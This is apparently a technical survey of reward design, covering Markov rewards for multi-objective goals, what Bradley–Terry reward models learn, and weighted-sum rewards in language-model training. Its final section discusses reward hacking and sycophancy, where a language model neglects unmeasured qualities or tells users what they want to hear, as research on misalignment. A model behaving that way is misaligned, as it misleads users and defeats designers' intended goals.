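A combination of two objectives may not have a Markov reward, even if each objective has one. Pitis illustrates this with an agent that can work or play at each step. Play earns 0.5 points with a discount factor of 0.5, and work earns 0.3 points with a discount factor of 0.9. The agent adds the two discounted totals with equal weights.

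| Plan | Value |
|---|---|
| Always play | 1.00 |
| Always work | 3.00 |
| Play once, then always work | 3.20 |
| Play twice, then always work | 3.18 |

The agent plays today and plans to work from tomorrow. The next day, the state and the weights are the same, so it again prefers to play once and then work. It keeps putting off work and ends up following the worst plan in the table.

Viewed from the start, play is worth 0.5 at the first step and work is worth 0.3, so the best plan begins with play. At the second step, play is worth $0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.25$ and work is worth $0.3 \times 0.9 = 0.27$, so the agent should switch to work. An agent that returns to equal weights at every step repeats the first comparison each time and keeps choosing play.

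Pitis proves that no choice of fixed weights avoids the problem in general. He adopts the premises of Harsanyi's theorem, so the combined value is a weighted sum of the objectives' values. He also requires dynamic consistency, meaning the agent ranks tomorrow's plans the same way today as it will tomorrow. The combined value then has its own discount factor, $\gamma$.

If two future plans are equally good for play but differ by $D$ for work, which has weight $w$, their combined values differ by $wD$. When the same step comes before both plans, work's own discount factor reduces this difference to $0.9\,wD$, while the combined discount factor reduces it to $\gamma wD$, so $\gamma$ must be 0.9. By the same reasoning, $\gamma$ must be 0.5 for two plans that differ only for play, which is a contradiction. If both objectives had the same discount factor, an ordinary weighted sum would work.

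Letting the weights change fixes this. After each step, the agent multiplies each objective's weight by that objective's discount factor and stores the result in its state. After one step, play has a weight of 0.5 and work has 0.9, so playing is worth 0.25 and working 0.27, and the agent starts work as planned. The reward for playing depends on the past under this scheme, but it is Markov again once the state includes the weights, which takes one extra number per objective. Storing the whole history would also work, but the number of possible histories grows exponentially with their length.

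Dynamic consistency also has a drawback, because the preferences at the first step govern all later steps. Pitis proposes moving the stored weights partway back towards the current preferences at each step, which he calls historical discounting. In one version of the example, the agent gradually comes to value an occasional break instead of constant play. With a factor of 0.9 on the stored weights, it plays once, works for 14 steps and then takes a break every 10 steps. Judged by the preferences at the first step, this plan is still worth 3.105 out of a possible 3.200.

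The same difficulty arises when two people want the same thing but differ in patience. In an example from Bahmani, Paul and colleagues (2026), in *Social Welfare under Heterogeneous Time Preferences*, Alice and Bob each earn $3 million a year from a hotel. Expanding it would cost each of them $1 million once and raise their earnings to $6 million a year from the following year. Alice's discount factor is ⅔ and Bob's is ⅓, so Alice would expand at once and Bob never would. An agent that maximizes the sum of their discounted earnings gets these totals:

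| When the hotel expands | Total (millions of dollars) |
|---|---|
| At once | 13.0 |
| After one year | 14.0 |
| After two years | 14.1 |
| After three years | 14.0 |
| Never | 13.5 |

The best plan is to wait two years and then expand the hotel. An agent that replanned each year with equal weights would always want to wait two more years, so it would never expand. An agent that can't count years does best by expanding with a fixed probability of about one in five each year, which gives an expected total of 13.7.

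Bahmani and colleagues prove that an agent serving several people in this way never needs to remember more than the number of steps so far. An algorithm can find the best plan in polynomial time if the discount factors aren't too close together. Restricting the agent to plans without memory makes the problem harder, since deciding whether any such plan reaches a given total is NP-hard.

Alice and Bob's combined discounting also isn't exponential. The total weight on giving each of them a dollar is 2 now, 1 after a year, 0.56 after two years and 0.33 after three, so it falls by half in the first year and by a smaller fraction in each later year. *Decoupling Time and Risk* (2026) develops a learning method for general discounting of this kind. Its policies can change over time, and they outperformed those of an earlier method that ignored the inconsistency such discounting causes.

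### Which multi-objective goals one reward can express

Even with equal discount factors, a single Markov reward can express few of the ways to combine several objectives. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, consider an agent with reward functions $R_1, \dots, R_k$ and a designer who ranks policies by some rule based on their expected discounted totals $J_1(\pi), \dots, J_k(\pi)$. They prove that if any single Markov reward gives the same ranking, then a weighted sum of the original rewards does too.

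A weighted sum passes because expectations and discounted sums are both linear:

$$\mathbb{E}\sum_t \gamma^t \sum_i w_i R_i = \sum_i w_i\, J_i(\pi).$$

The proof of the converse resembles the reasoning behind Harsanyi's theorem. The value of a policy under any Markov reward is a linear function of how often the policy takes each action in each state. If that value depends only on the totals $J_1, \dots, J_k$, it must be a linear function of them.

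A one-hour decision is enough to show how other rules fail. The software agent can fix a bug, write a page or do nothing, and its policy assigns a probability to each action. Suppose a Markov reward gives $r_b$ for fixing the bug, $r_p$ for writing the page and $r_0$ for doing nothing.

| Policy | Expected bugs | Expected pages | Smaller of the two | Expected Markov reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
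| Fix a bug | 1 | 0 | 0 | $r_b$ |
| Write a page | 0 | 1 | 0 | $r_p$ |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | $r_0$ |
| Flip a coin between bug and page | ½ | ½ | ½ | $\tfrac12 r_b + \tfrac12 r_p$ |

Suppose the designer ranks policies by the smaller of the two expected amounts. The first three policies tie, so $r_b$, $r_p$ and $r_0$ must be equal. But then the coin flip earns the same reward as the others, although the designer prefers it. A Markov reward can express a worst-case rule only if one objective has the lowest total under every policy, so that the other objectives never affect the ranking.

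Now suppose that bugs have strict priority and pages only break ties. Writing a page must beat doing nothing, so $r_p > r_0$. But even a tiny probability $\varepsilon$ of fixing a bug, with nothing done otherwise, must beat writing a page for certain:

$$\varepsilon r_b + (1-\varepsilon)\,r_0 > r_p \quad\text{for every } \varepsilon > 0.$$

As $\varepsilon$ shrinks, the left side approaches $r_0$, so the inequality eventually fails. With rewards of 1,000 for a bug, 1 for a page and 0 for nothing, it fails once $\varepsilon$ falls to one in a thousand. Lexicographic rules pass only in degenerate cases, such as when all objectives rank policies the same way or in exactly opposite ways.

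Skalse and Abate prove similar results for rules that count how many objectives reach a target and rules that maximize one objective once another has reached a target. They also show that a Markov reward can't make an agent risk-averse about its return. If two rewards have the same fixed discount factor of 0.5 or more and rank all possible paths in the same order, one reward's returns must be a rescaled and shifted copy of the other's. So no reward has a return equal to, say, the square root of another reward's return.

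These results depend on what it means to express a goal. Skalse and Abate require the reward to rank every pair of policies correctly. If the reward only has to make one chosen policy optimal, the problem is trivial for any deterministic policy that depends only on the current state, because the designer can give 1 point for each action that follows the policy. But she would have to know the policy already. Training also rarely finds the best policy in a complex environment, so a reward needs to rank the imperfect ones correctly.

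### Larger states and approximations

In 2021 David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Sutton went beyond the reward hypothesis by proposing that maximizing reward could account for intelligence and all its associated abilities. Peter Vamplew and colleagues replied that a single reward can encourage unsafe behaviour where safety is critical, and that agents should have several. The theorems narrow the disagreement about what a single reward can express, but they don't settle which approach is better for building intelligent systems. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025), for example, accepts that the Markov Reward Theorem settles the reward hypothesis on its own terms, but questions whether maximizing reward describes open-ended evolution.

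The usual defence of a single reward is that the designer can add information to the state, which works if the goal violates only temporal $\gamma$-indifference. For instance, an agent that maximizes the expected square root of its total should prefer a certain 1 point to an even chance of 0 or 3 when it has nothing, but should take the gamble when it already has 10 points. If the state includes the running total, a Markov reward can equal the change in the square root at each step. *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (2025) uses a running quantity of this kind, called a stock, to solve planning problems that cannot be solved without it. Abel and Ho mention that this approach makes it possible to pursue the goal of keeping a total within a given range.

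Enlarging the state doesn't help when a goal violates independence or continuity. In the one-hour decision, a Markov reward failed even though the agent had no past to remember.

| Goal | Condition it violates | Does a larger state help? |
|---|---|---|
| Finish a project | temporal $\gamma$-indifference | yes, with a count of hours |
| Combine objectives with different discount factors | temporal $\gamma$-indifference | yes, with a weight for each objective |
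| Maximize the average, over runs, of the smaller total | temporal $\gamma$-indifference | yes, with running totals |
| Maximize the smaller of two average totals | independence | no |
| Maximize one average while another meets a limit | independence and continuity | no |
| Give one objective strict priority | continuity | no |

For strict priorities, the alternative is a reward with several entries. In *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025) drop continuity but keep the other von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions and memorylessness. The reward at each step becomes a list of numbers, the multiplier becomes a matrix, and the agent compares expected returns entry by entry from left to right. Two entries are enough if one outcome is so bad that no benefit justifies any chance of it, and preferences among the remaining outcomes are continuous. The agent first maximizes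 the probability of avoiding that outcome and then its expected reward. Optimal policies here keep many of the convenient properties they have with a single reward, but optimal policies for problems with a limit on an average do not.

Enlarging the state also has drawbacks. On a ten-hour project, the software agent can fix up to 40 bugs or write up to 20 pages. A state that records both totals could need up to 861 versions of each original state, and the agent may have to learn what to do in each. The designer must also know in advance which parts of the past matter.

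Another option is to keep the state and the reward but replace the sum over time with a different rule. *Recursive Reward Aggregation* (2025) uses rules such as the maximum, which suits a drug search where only the best compound counts, and the minimum, which suits a self-driving car that should be judged by its worst moment. *Welfarist Control Design* (2026) suggests multiplying rewards when those at different times have no common scale. These rules don't always remove the need for memory. If an agent has already found a compound that scores 3, and its next attempt will score 0 or 5 with equal probability, its expected best score is 4. The agent needs to remember the 3 to calculate this, because the next attempt's average score of 2.5 isn't enough on its own.

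Some problems need more than one rule because their goals apply over different timescales. A commuter may have a travel budget for the month and also a meeting she can't be late for. *It's a matter of timescale* (Mertens, Alegre and colleagues, 2026) argues that the main methods for multi-objective reinforcement learning each handle curved utility on only one timescale.

A designer can also accept an approximation. In Pitis's example, always working is the best policy without memory and achieves 3.00 of a possible 3.20. The hotel agent that expands at random loses about 3% of the best total. But in the one-hour decision, an agent that maximizes a weighted sum with unequal positive weights always picks the same task, so the smaller of its two expected amounts is 0 instead of the ½ it would get from a coin flip. With equal weights, it has no reason to prefer the coin flip to either task. Skalse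 and Abate leave open how large the loss from such approximations can be in general.

A reward that approximates a goal well in one environment may approximate it poorly in another. Skalse and Abate give the example of an agent that should always be able to return to its starting point, whether or not it ever does. For a building with a known layout, a designer can list the rooms with no way back and penalize entering them. The same list would be wrong in another building, and Skalse and Abate prove that no ordinary reward expresses this kind of goal in every environment.

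Most algorithms that learn a reward from people's judgments nevertheless fit a single Markov reward. If the people's preferences don't have that form, the algorithm will still return a reward, but it will misrepresent those preferences, and collecting more judgments won't remove the error.

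## What form a reward model learned from comparisons takes

Because the Bradley–Terry formula uses only the difference between two answers' scores, comparisons don't determine where zero is on the scale. They determine the scale's unit only if the developer makes an assumption about how noisy people's choices are. The developer also has to decide how the model combines different qualities of an answer, and several ways of combining them may fit the available comparisons equally well.

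### What comparisons determine

Suppose people prefer answer P to answer Q 73% of the time, and Q to R 73% of the time. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 for P, Q and R fit these choices, and so do 102, 101 and 100. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model* (2026), a review of the theory, explains that the scores are unique up to an added constant if the comparisons connect all the items. Requiring the scores to sum to zero, for example, fixes the constant.

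People rarely compare answers to different prompts, though, so each prompt can have its own constant. This does no harm if training only has to find the best answer to each prompt. But as *ResponseRank* (2025) points out, scores are comparable only between items linked by similar training comparisons. If people have compared poems only with poems and programs only with programs, a poem's score of 5 and a program's score of 3 don't show that the poem is better. A single score also isn't the probability that an answer is correct. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) recommends a separate calibration step for anyone who needs that probability.

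The size of a point on the reward scale depends on an assumption about noise. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) derives the Bradley–Terry formula from a more general model in which the quality of each answer is uncertain. The derivation assumes that the noise follows a logistic distribution, which is bell-shaped, with a scale of exactly 1. At that scale, a gap of 1 point means that the higher-scoring answer is preferred 73% of the time. With a scale of 2, the same 73% would mean a gap of 2 points. Doubling every score doesn't change how the answers rank, but in reinforcement learning it has the same effect as halving the penalty for drifting from the starting model.

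If the reward is a weighted sum of attributes, comparisons can still determine the ratio of the weights, and so the rate of exchange between attributes. *The Missing Coefficients* (2026) shows that choices depend only on each weight divided by the noise level. Weights of 1 and 2 with a noise level of 1 produce the same choices as weights of 2 and 4 with a noise level of 2. Requiring the weights to sum to 1 removes the ambiguity and gives ⅓ and ⅔. The pairs also have to vary enough to separate the weights. If the more helpful answer in every pair is also more accurate by the same margin, the choices determine only the sum of the two weights.

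The gap between two answers' scores measures how consistently people prefer one to the other, not necessarily how much better it is. If 99% of people prefer an answer without a typo to the same answer with one, the gap is 4.6 points. If people split 60 to 40 over two pieces of medical advice, the gap is only 0.4 points, although the choice may matter far more. Score gaps therefore need not match the gaps on a utility scale built from gambles.

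Sometimes no set of scores fits. With the scores above, people should prefer P to R 88% of the time, because the two gaps of 1 point add up to 2. If they prefer P only 73% of the time, no scores can reproduce all three percentages, even though the ranking is consistent. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) gives a general test, which is that exact scores exist only if the log-odds for each pair sum to zero around every cycle of comparisons. Even when the percentages pass this test, the scores may not reflect people's considered preferences. If people habitually pick concise answers when they aren't paying attention, scores can fit their choices perfectly and still rank a concise answer above one they would prefer on reflection.

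### Scores without a zero

Comparisons don't determine where zero falls on a reward model's scale, which matters when a designer combines two reward models by anything other than a weighted sum. Suppose one model scores helpfulness and another scores safety. Adding 10 to every helpfulness score leaves every comparison of helpfulness unchanged.

| | Helpfulness | Safety | Sum | Product | Minimum |
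|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer 1 | 1 | 5 | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| Answer 2 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 6 | 2 |
| Answer 1 after the shift | 11 | 5 | 16 | 55 | 5 |
| Answer 2 after the shift | 12 | 3 | 15 | 36 | 3 |

The sum favours the first answer before and after the shift, while the product and the minimum switch from the second answer to the first. Every power mean other than the plain average has this problem, and many are undefined for negative scores, which Bradley–Terry models often produce. For the same reason, asking whether preferences are homothetic is meaningless for such scores.

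Ratings from 1 to 5 don't provide a meaningful zero either. If we relabelled the scale from 0 to 4, ratings of 4 and 2 would become 3 and 1, and the first would be three times the second instead of twice. The designer has to choose the zero, for example by subtracting the score of a reference answer to the same prompt. Some designers do this before applying a curve such as the log-sigmoid. Zero then means "as good as the reference", so a better reference leads to different trade-offs.

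### Architectures as assumptions

Developers also choose a functional form when they design the network. In the table, $x$ is the prompt, $y$ is the answer, and $s_k$ is the answer's score on attribute $k$.

| Design | Reward | Rates of exchange |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-made features | $\sum_k w_k\,\phi_k(x,y)$ | fixed between features |
| Attribute scores with fixed weights | $\sum_k w_k\,s_k(x,y)$ | the same for every prompt and answer |
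| Weights that depend on the prompt | $\sum_k g_k(x)\,s_k(x,y)$ | the same for all answers to one prompt |
| Weights that depend on the answer too | $\sum_k g_k(x,y)\,s_k(x,y)$ | can change from answer to answer |
| Single network | $r(x,y)$ | can depend on anything |

**Hand-made features.** Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from an agent's behaviour. In its simplest versions, the designer lists features, such as a car's speed and its distance from other cars, and the algorithm learns a weight for each. In *Online Convex Optimization Perspective for Learning from Dynamically Revealed Preferences*, Chen and Kılınç-Karzan (2021) make a similar assumption about an agent whose choices they observe. They show that CES and Cobb–Douglas utility can take this form but Leontief utility can't. For Cobb–Douglas utility, the features are the logarithms of the amounts of the goods.

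A reward that is linear in its features doesn't have to be separable in the goods. The coding agent's utility, $10r + 3rt + p$, is linear in the features $r$, $rt$ and $p$, although tests and pages aren't separable. A designer who leaves out the feature $rt$ can't represent this utility with any choice of weights.

**Attribute scores with fixed weights.** A network learns to score each attribute, and the designer makes the reward a weighted sum of the scores. In *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) train one network to produce both a single Bradley–Terry score and separate scores for attributes such as helpfulness and correctness. One version of their reward is the plain average of the attribute scores. *UniARM* (2026) lets users change the weights when the language model generates text, but for any one setting the rates of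 exchange between attributes are the same for every answer.

Zhang and colleagues optimised a small language model against several reward models, using prompts unlike those in the reward models' training data, and had a larger reward model judge the answers. Their joint design produced better answers than the alternatives. The version that used only the Bradley–Terry score did about as well as the version that also averaged in the attribute scores, so the benefit seems to come from what the shared network learns, not from the rule for combining scores. They argue that attribute scores force the language model to balance different qualities, but an average lets a gain on one attribute offset an equal loss on another.

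**Weights that depend on the prompt.** Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*, consider fixed weights too rigid, because safety should count for much more when a prompt invites a dangerous answer than when it asks for help with maths. Their model, ArmoRM, predicts 19 attribute scores. A small network called a gate uses the prompt to set the weights on these scores, which sum to 1.

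ArmoRM learns its attribute scores from ratings because turning ratings into comparisons discards information. For example, a pair of answers rated 1 and 5 would get the same label as a pair rated 2 and 3. The gate then learns from comparisons. Because the scores already have a unit, the gate's training includes an adjustable multiplier, starting at 100, that converts gaps between scores into Bradley–Terry points. Most of the scores rise with an answer's length, so the developers also subtract a multiple of the verbosity score from each score.

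ArmoRM scored 89.0 on RewardBench, a test of how well reward models pick the better answer, against 83.6 for the Bradley–Terry model that supplied its underlying network. The two models also differ in training data and in the correction for length, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the gate. For a given prompt, the weights are fixed and ArmoRM is still a weighted sum. If the gate gives safety a weight of 0.7 and helpfulness 0.3, a point of safety is worth about 2.3 points of helpfulness however unsafe the answer is, so ArmoRM can't express a rule that helpfulness counts only once an answer is safe.

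*Beyond Routing Weights* (Wang, Mu and colleagues, 2026) describes a later model of this kind, trained on comparisons alone, without attribute labels. The model has 20 linear scoring functions, called experts, and a gate that weights them. It picked the preferred answer in 84% of pairs from one dataset and 69% from a Reddit dataset. The researchers found that the gate's weights are a poor guide to what each expert contributes, so they measure the contribution by multiplying an expert's weight by the gap between its scores for the two answers. An expert with a weight of 0.5 and a gap of 0.2 contributes 0.1 points to the decision, while one with a weight of 0.1 and a gap of 3 contributes 0.3.

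**Weights that depend on the answer too.** *PrefMoE* (2026) scores sequences of states and actions, and its gate takes the whole sequence as input. A gate like this could give tests more weight when more of the program runs, so the reward need not be separable even for one prompt. The zero point of each expert's scores also matters with such a gate. Adding 10 to one expert's scores raises an answer's reward by 6 if the gate gives that expert a weight of 0.6, but by only 2 if the weight is 0.2.

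**A single network.** Many widely used reward models output a single number, without separate attribute scores. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) tests five reward models, of which only ArmoRM predicts separate attributes. Another of the five, Skywork-Reward, has 8 billion parameters and was trained on 80,000 pairs of answers. Such a network has no explicit assumption about separability built in, but it also has no attribute weights that a developer could inspect to find its rates of exchange. Those rates depend on which comparisons were in the data and how the network generalizes from them.

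### A good fit that leads to a bad choice

A reward model with the wrong functional form can fit the comparisons well and still lead an agent to make very bad choices. Suppose a user has equally weighted Cobb–Douglas utility and compares only bundles in which each amount is within 10% of 6 units of A and 3 of B. Near that point she would trade A for B at a rate of 2 to 1, so a linear reward model learns weights of 1 and 2 and scores bundles by $a + 2b$. Its ranking differs from hers only for pairs whose products $ab$ differ by about 1% or less, so it would correctly predict almost all new comparisons from the same range.

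An agent with 12 hours maximizes this reward. A unit of A takes 1 hour, and the time for a unit of B rises from 2 hours to 2.1. An hour on A earns 1 point and an hour on B earns $2/2.1 = 0.95$, so the agent completes 12 units of A and none of B. The user wants 6 units of A and 2.86 of B. The reward model scores the agent's bundle about 2.4% higher than hers, at 12 points against 11.7, but the agent's bundle has zero value under her own utility function.

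A learned function with roughly the right curve does much less harm. CES utility with $\rho = -1$ and weights of ⅔ on A and ⅓ on B has the same rate of exchange at A = 6 and B = 3 as the other two functions. The table shows the best bundles under each function.

| Utility | B takes 2 hours | B takes 2.1 hours | B takes 8 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, $a + 2b$ | any mix | 12 and 0 | 12 and 0 |
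| Cobb–Douglas | 6 and 3 | 6 and 2.86 | 6 and 0.75 |
| CES, ρ = −1 | 6 and 3 | 5.93 and 2.89 | 4 and 1 |

If the user's utility is the CES function but the reward model assumes Cobb–Douglas, the agent chooses almost exactly what she wants when B takes 2.1 hours. When B takes 8 hours, she gets 10% less utility than she could have. If the reward model is linear, she gets no utility after a 5% rise in the time B takes.

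Accuracy on held-out comparisons measures how well a reward model fits in the region the data cover, but training searches for whatever scores highest, which can lie outside that region. The penalty for drifting from the starting model limits how far the search goes but doesn't correct the rate of exchange. More comparisons near 6 and 3 wouldn't help, because they would only confirm the ratio of 1 to 2. A single comparison between 12 units of A alone and the bundle of 6 and 3 would be far more useful, because the linear model gives both bundles 12 points while the user strongly prefers the second.

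### Evidence from simulated and real judgments

Kitch and Shah (2026), in *Learning What Evaluators Value*, measured how much error results from wrongly assuming a linear form. They simulated evaluators with linear, Cobb–Douglas and Leontief utility over two criteria, and used their overall ratings instead of comparisons. They compared linear regression with a flexible method, which assumes only that a higher score on one criterion never lowers the overall rating. With 50 ratings from a Leontief evaluator, the average error of linear regression was 1.2 times that of the flexible method. With 1,000 ratings, it was over 13 times that of the flexible method, because linear regression had stopped improving at around 400. For linear evaluators, the two methods did about equally well.

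On hotel reviews from Tripadvisor, the flexible method predicted travellers' overall ratings from six separate ratings with only 8% to 12% less error than linear regression. Much of the error was noise that no function of the six ratings could predict. After subtracting an estimate of that noise, Kitch and Shah found that the flexible method reduced the remaining error by 54% to 69%. The function it learned was curved, so raising service from one star to two changed the predicted overall rating a lot, while raising it from four to five barely changed it. A linear model can therefore predict ratings nearly as well as a better model while being much further from the function behind them, and that distance affects an agent that optimises the linear model.

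Kitch and Shah also prove that, for some preferences, any sum of separate curves for each criterion ranks a fixed share of all pairs wrongly, even after a further transformation of the total. This is a worst case, and interactions don't always improve predictions. In *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance* (2026), models predicted users' choices with 59.7% accuracy from four features, and with 59.5% accuracy when all six pairwise interactions were added. Each feature had only two levels, so the experiment couldn't have detected a curve.

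Leaving out a good can matter as much as choosing the wrong form. Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, collected real judgments for 42 prediction tasks, such as which papers a conference accepts and which stories readers vote for. They compared models that use only scores on stated criteria with models that also use the full text. They estimate that stated criteria capture at least 85% of the preference in coding, maths, journalism and law, and 61% to 85% in humour, creative writing and peer review. The criteria-only models combined the scores with a neural network, which can represent curves and interactions, so the remaining gap between the two kinds of model probably comes from qualities that the criteria don't capture.

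### How an assumed form replaces data

Balcan and colleagues show how much assuming a form for the utility function reduces the data a learner needs. When the learner chooses a buyer's prices and budgets, it must recover her utility function exactly. When prices and budgets are random, it may mispredict at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of new purchases. One of the forms they study is separable piecewise-linear utility, which adds up the utility from each good, where each good's utility curve is made of straight segments with falling slopes.

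| Utility | Purchases needed at random prices | Purchases needed at chosen prices |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | $d/\varepsilon$ | $nd$ |
| Separable piecewise-linear | $\kappa d/\varepsilon$, if segment lengths are known | $n\kappa d$ |
| CES | $d/\varepsilon$, if $\rho$ is known | 2 |
| Leontief | a constant number | 1 |

Here $d$ is the number of goods, $\kappa$ is the largest number of segments for any good, and $n$ is the number of bits needed to write each parameter. Apart from the 1 and the 2, the entries omit constant and logarithmic factors.

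The differences come from how much each purchase reveals. A CES buyer buys some of every good, so one bundle of ten goods contains nine independent ratios. A second purchase shows how the ratios change with prices, which gives $\rho$ and then all the weights. For a Leontief buyer, the proportions in one bundle are the parameters.

Each purchase by a linear buyer settles only one yes-or-no question, such as whether a unit of B is worth more than 8 units of A, so the learner has to keep halving the range of possible values. If a unit of B is worth between 0 and 16 units of A, narrowing that range to a width of 1/64 takes ten purchases, and the learner must repeat this for each additional good. If utility is piecewise linear, the learner also has to vary the budget to find where each segment ends. A comparison between two answers also gives only a yes or no, and people's replies are noisy.

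The saving depends on the assumption being correct. With two goods, if the buyer shifts towards the good that has become relatively cheaper, some CES function fits any two purchases, so two purchases can't show that her utility has another form. Balcan and colleagues also consider buyers who sometimes depart from the assumed form. The learner can still come within $\varepsilon$ of the best predictor of that form, but the data required grow with $1/\varepsilon^2$ instead of $1/\varepsilon$. This guarantee covers new purchases only if their prices come from the same distribution as the old ones, so it would not have protected the Cobb–Douglas user if B had always taken 2 hours in the data.

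Balcan and colleagues cite a proof by Eyal Beigman and Rakesh Vohra that no finite number of purchases guarantees accurate predictions if the learner assumes only that more is never worse and that returns don't increase. The learner can find a function that explains every past purchase, but that function may predict the next one wrongly.

Kitch and Shah can assume even less because they observe overall ratings and each criterion has only a few levels. Their method still needs much more data when the evaluator isn't linear. With $N$ ratings and $d$ criteria, the error bound shrinks roughly as $N^{-1/d}$, compared with $1/N$ for a linear evaluator. For six criteria, halving the bound takes 64 times as many ratings, compared with twice as many in the linear case.

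Their method is a compromise between the two. It penalizes departures from a linear function and uses held-out ratings to choose the size of the penalty, so the fit can stay close to linear when data are scarce and depart further from linear when there are enough ratings to justify it. In about half of their simulations, the chosen penalty fell between the two extremes. The same technique works with other starting forms, so a designer who expects the goods to complement each other could start from Cobb–Douglas utility.

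## Weighted sums in language-model training and how they fail

Developers who train a language model usually score each answer on several criteria, such as whether it is correct, follows a required format, and stays within a length limit. Most developers combine the scores in a weighted sum, the linear form of utility.

### Current practice

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a reasoning model. For the first version, R1-Zero, the reward on maths and coding problems was the sum of an accuracy score and a format score, weighted equally. The format score checked that the model had put its reasoning between designated tags. R1-Zero sometimes mixed English and Chinese, so for R1 the developers added a third term, the share of words in the reasoning that were in the target language. This slightly lowered the model's performance, but they kept the term because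 people found the reasoning easier to read.

Other developers use unequal weights. *ReasonXL* (2026) gives accuracy a weight of 1, using the right language 0.2, and format 0.1. *OmniSapiens* (2026) gives the task score 0.8 and format 0.2, then adds a penalty for overlong answers with a weight of 0.75. *Distill Where the Student Goes* (2026) puts three scores on a scale from 0 to 1. It started with equal weights, then halved the weight on answering in the right language so that this term wouldn't dominate early training.

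The weights make it easy to work out which goals take priority. Suppose accuracy, format and length are each scored between 0 and 1. With weights of 1, 0.2 and 0.1, a correct answer earns at least 1 point and a wrong one at most 0.3, so accuracy has strict priority. If all three weights are 1, a wrong answer with the right format and length earns 2 points, more than the 1 point for a correct answer that fails both checks.

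A weighted sum also suits the standard training algorithms. Shen, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization*, explain that these algorithms all maximise the expected value of a single number. Hugging Face's *GRPO Trainer*, part of a widely used software library, accepts several reward functions and adds up their outputs with the developer's weights. GRPO stands for group relative policy optimization, the method DeepSeek used. The model writes a group of answers to each prompt, 16 in DeepSeek's case, and the algorithm converts each answer's reward $r_i$ into an advantage:

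$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}.$$

The mean and standard deviation are those of the group. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

DeepSeek instead trained separate reward models for helpfulness and safety. Every general prompt belonged to either the helpfulness data or the safety data, and only the matching reward model scored the answer, so helpfulness could not offset a lack of safety within a single answer's score. The balance between the two depends partly on how many prompts of each kind the developers include, and the formula has no explicit weight for it.

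### Goods that nobody measures

Economists studied the effects of incomplete rewards long before language models existed. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, discuss proposals to pay teachers according to their students' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would spend more time on the basic skills tested and less on encouraging curiosity and creative thinking.

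Suppose a school pays a teacher $\alpha$ for each unit of effort on basic skills and can't measure her effort on creative thinking, though she puts some in anyway. If the school measures basic skills without error, the best rate of pay in Holmstrom and Milgrom's model is

$$\alpha = B_1 - B_2\,\frac{C_{12}}{C_{22}}.$$

$B_1$ is the value to the school of a little more effort on basic skills, and $B_2$ is the value of a little more effort on creative thinking. $C$ is the teacher's cost of effort, and the subscripts denote its second derivatives. The ratio $C_{12}/C_{22}$ is the effort she withdraws from creative thinking for each unit she adds to basic skills. The school should therefore pay her the value of the measured work minus the value of the unmeasured work it displaces.

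If $B_1$ is 3, $B_2$ is 4 and each added unit of basic skills displaces half a unit of creative thinking, the best rate is 1. If it displaces a whole unit, the formula gives −1, and the school would do better to pay a fixed wage than to reward test results. If the two kinds of teaching support each other, so that each added unit of basic skills adds half a unit of creative thinking, the best rate rises to 5.

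Holmstrom and Milgrom also prove that a fixed wage can be best even when the agent doesn't mind risk. Their example is a building contractor who will do a certain amount of work without a bonus and can move effort freely between tasks. The homeowner can measure whether he finishes on time but not his attention to detail, and the job is worthless to her without any. Any bonus for finishing on time would lead him to put all his effort into speed.

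A language model doesn't work for a wage, but its earlier training leaves it with habits, such as explaining its steps, that a new reward may not measure. Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, adapt the theory to this case. They assume that a trained model behaves as if it divided a limited amount of effort among several qualities, with diminishing returns on each. Let $w_i$ be the designer's true weight on quality $i$, $r_i$ its weight in the reward, and $\lambda$ the extent to which the reward drives behaviour. The model then acts on the weights

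$$\tilde w_i = \begin{cases} \lambda r_i + (1-\lambda)w_i & \text{if the reward measures quality } i\\ (1-\lambda)w_i & \text{if it does not.}\end{cases}$$

Wang and Huang prove that no unmeasured quality gets more effort than the designer would want, and that at an interior solution it typically gets less. Suppose user satisfaction, accuracy and careful sourcing each have a true weight of 1, and $\lambda$ is ½. The reward gives satisfaction a weight of 2, accuracy ½, and sourcing, which it doesn't measure, 0. The model acts on the average of the true weights and the reward's weights, which is 1.5 for satisfaction, 0.75 for accuracy and 0.5 for sourcing. If each quality grows with the square root of effort, the three get 73%, 18% and 8% of the effort instead of a third each. Wang and Huang explain sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, in the same way. Human raters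 often can't distinguish a pleasing wrong answer from an unwelcome correct one, so their judgments give satisfaction too much weight.

They also conclude that, if all qualities respond to effort in the same way, any quality with a reward weight above its true weight gets too much effort. This isn't always true. For example, with reward weights of 5 on satisfaction and 1.2 on accuracy, accuracy would get only 12% of the effort. Their model also rules out cases where work on one quality improves another. In the teacher example, this kind of improvement made rewarding basic skills more attractive.

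Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2020), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, ask what happens if an agent optimises an incomplete reward without limit. The world has several attributes that a person values, and the reward covers only some of them. They assume that

- the person's utility rises with every attribute,
- every attribute uses up a shared, limited resource,
- the reward is continuous and rises with every attribute it covers,
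- each attribute has a lower bound,
- the agent eventually gets as much reward as the constraints allow.

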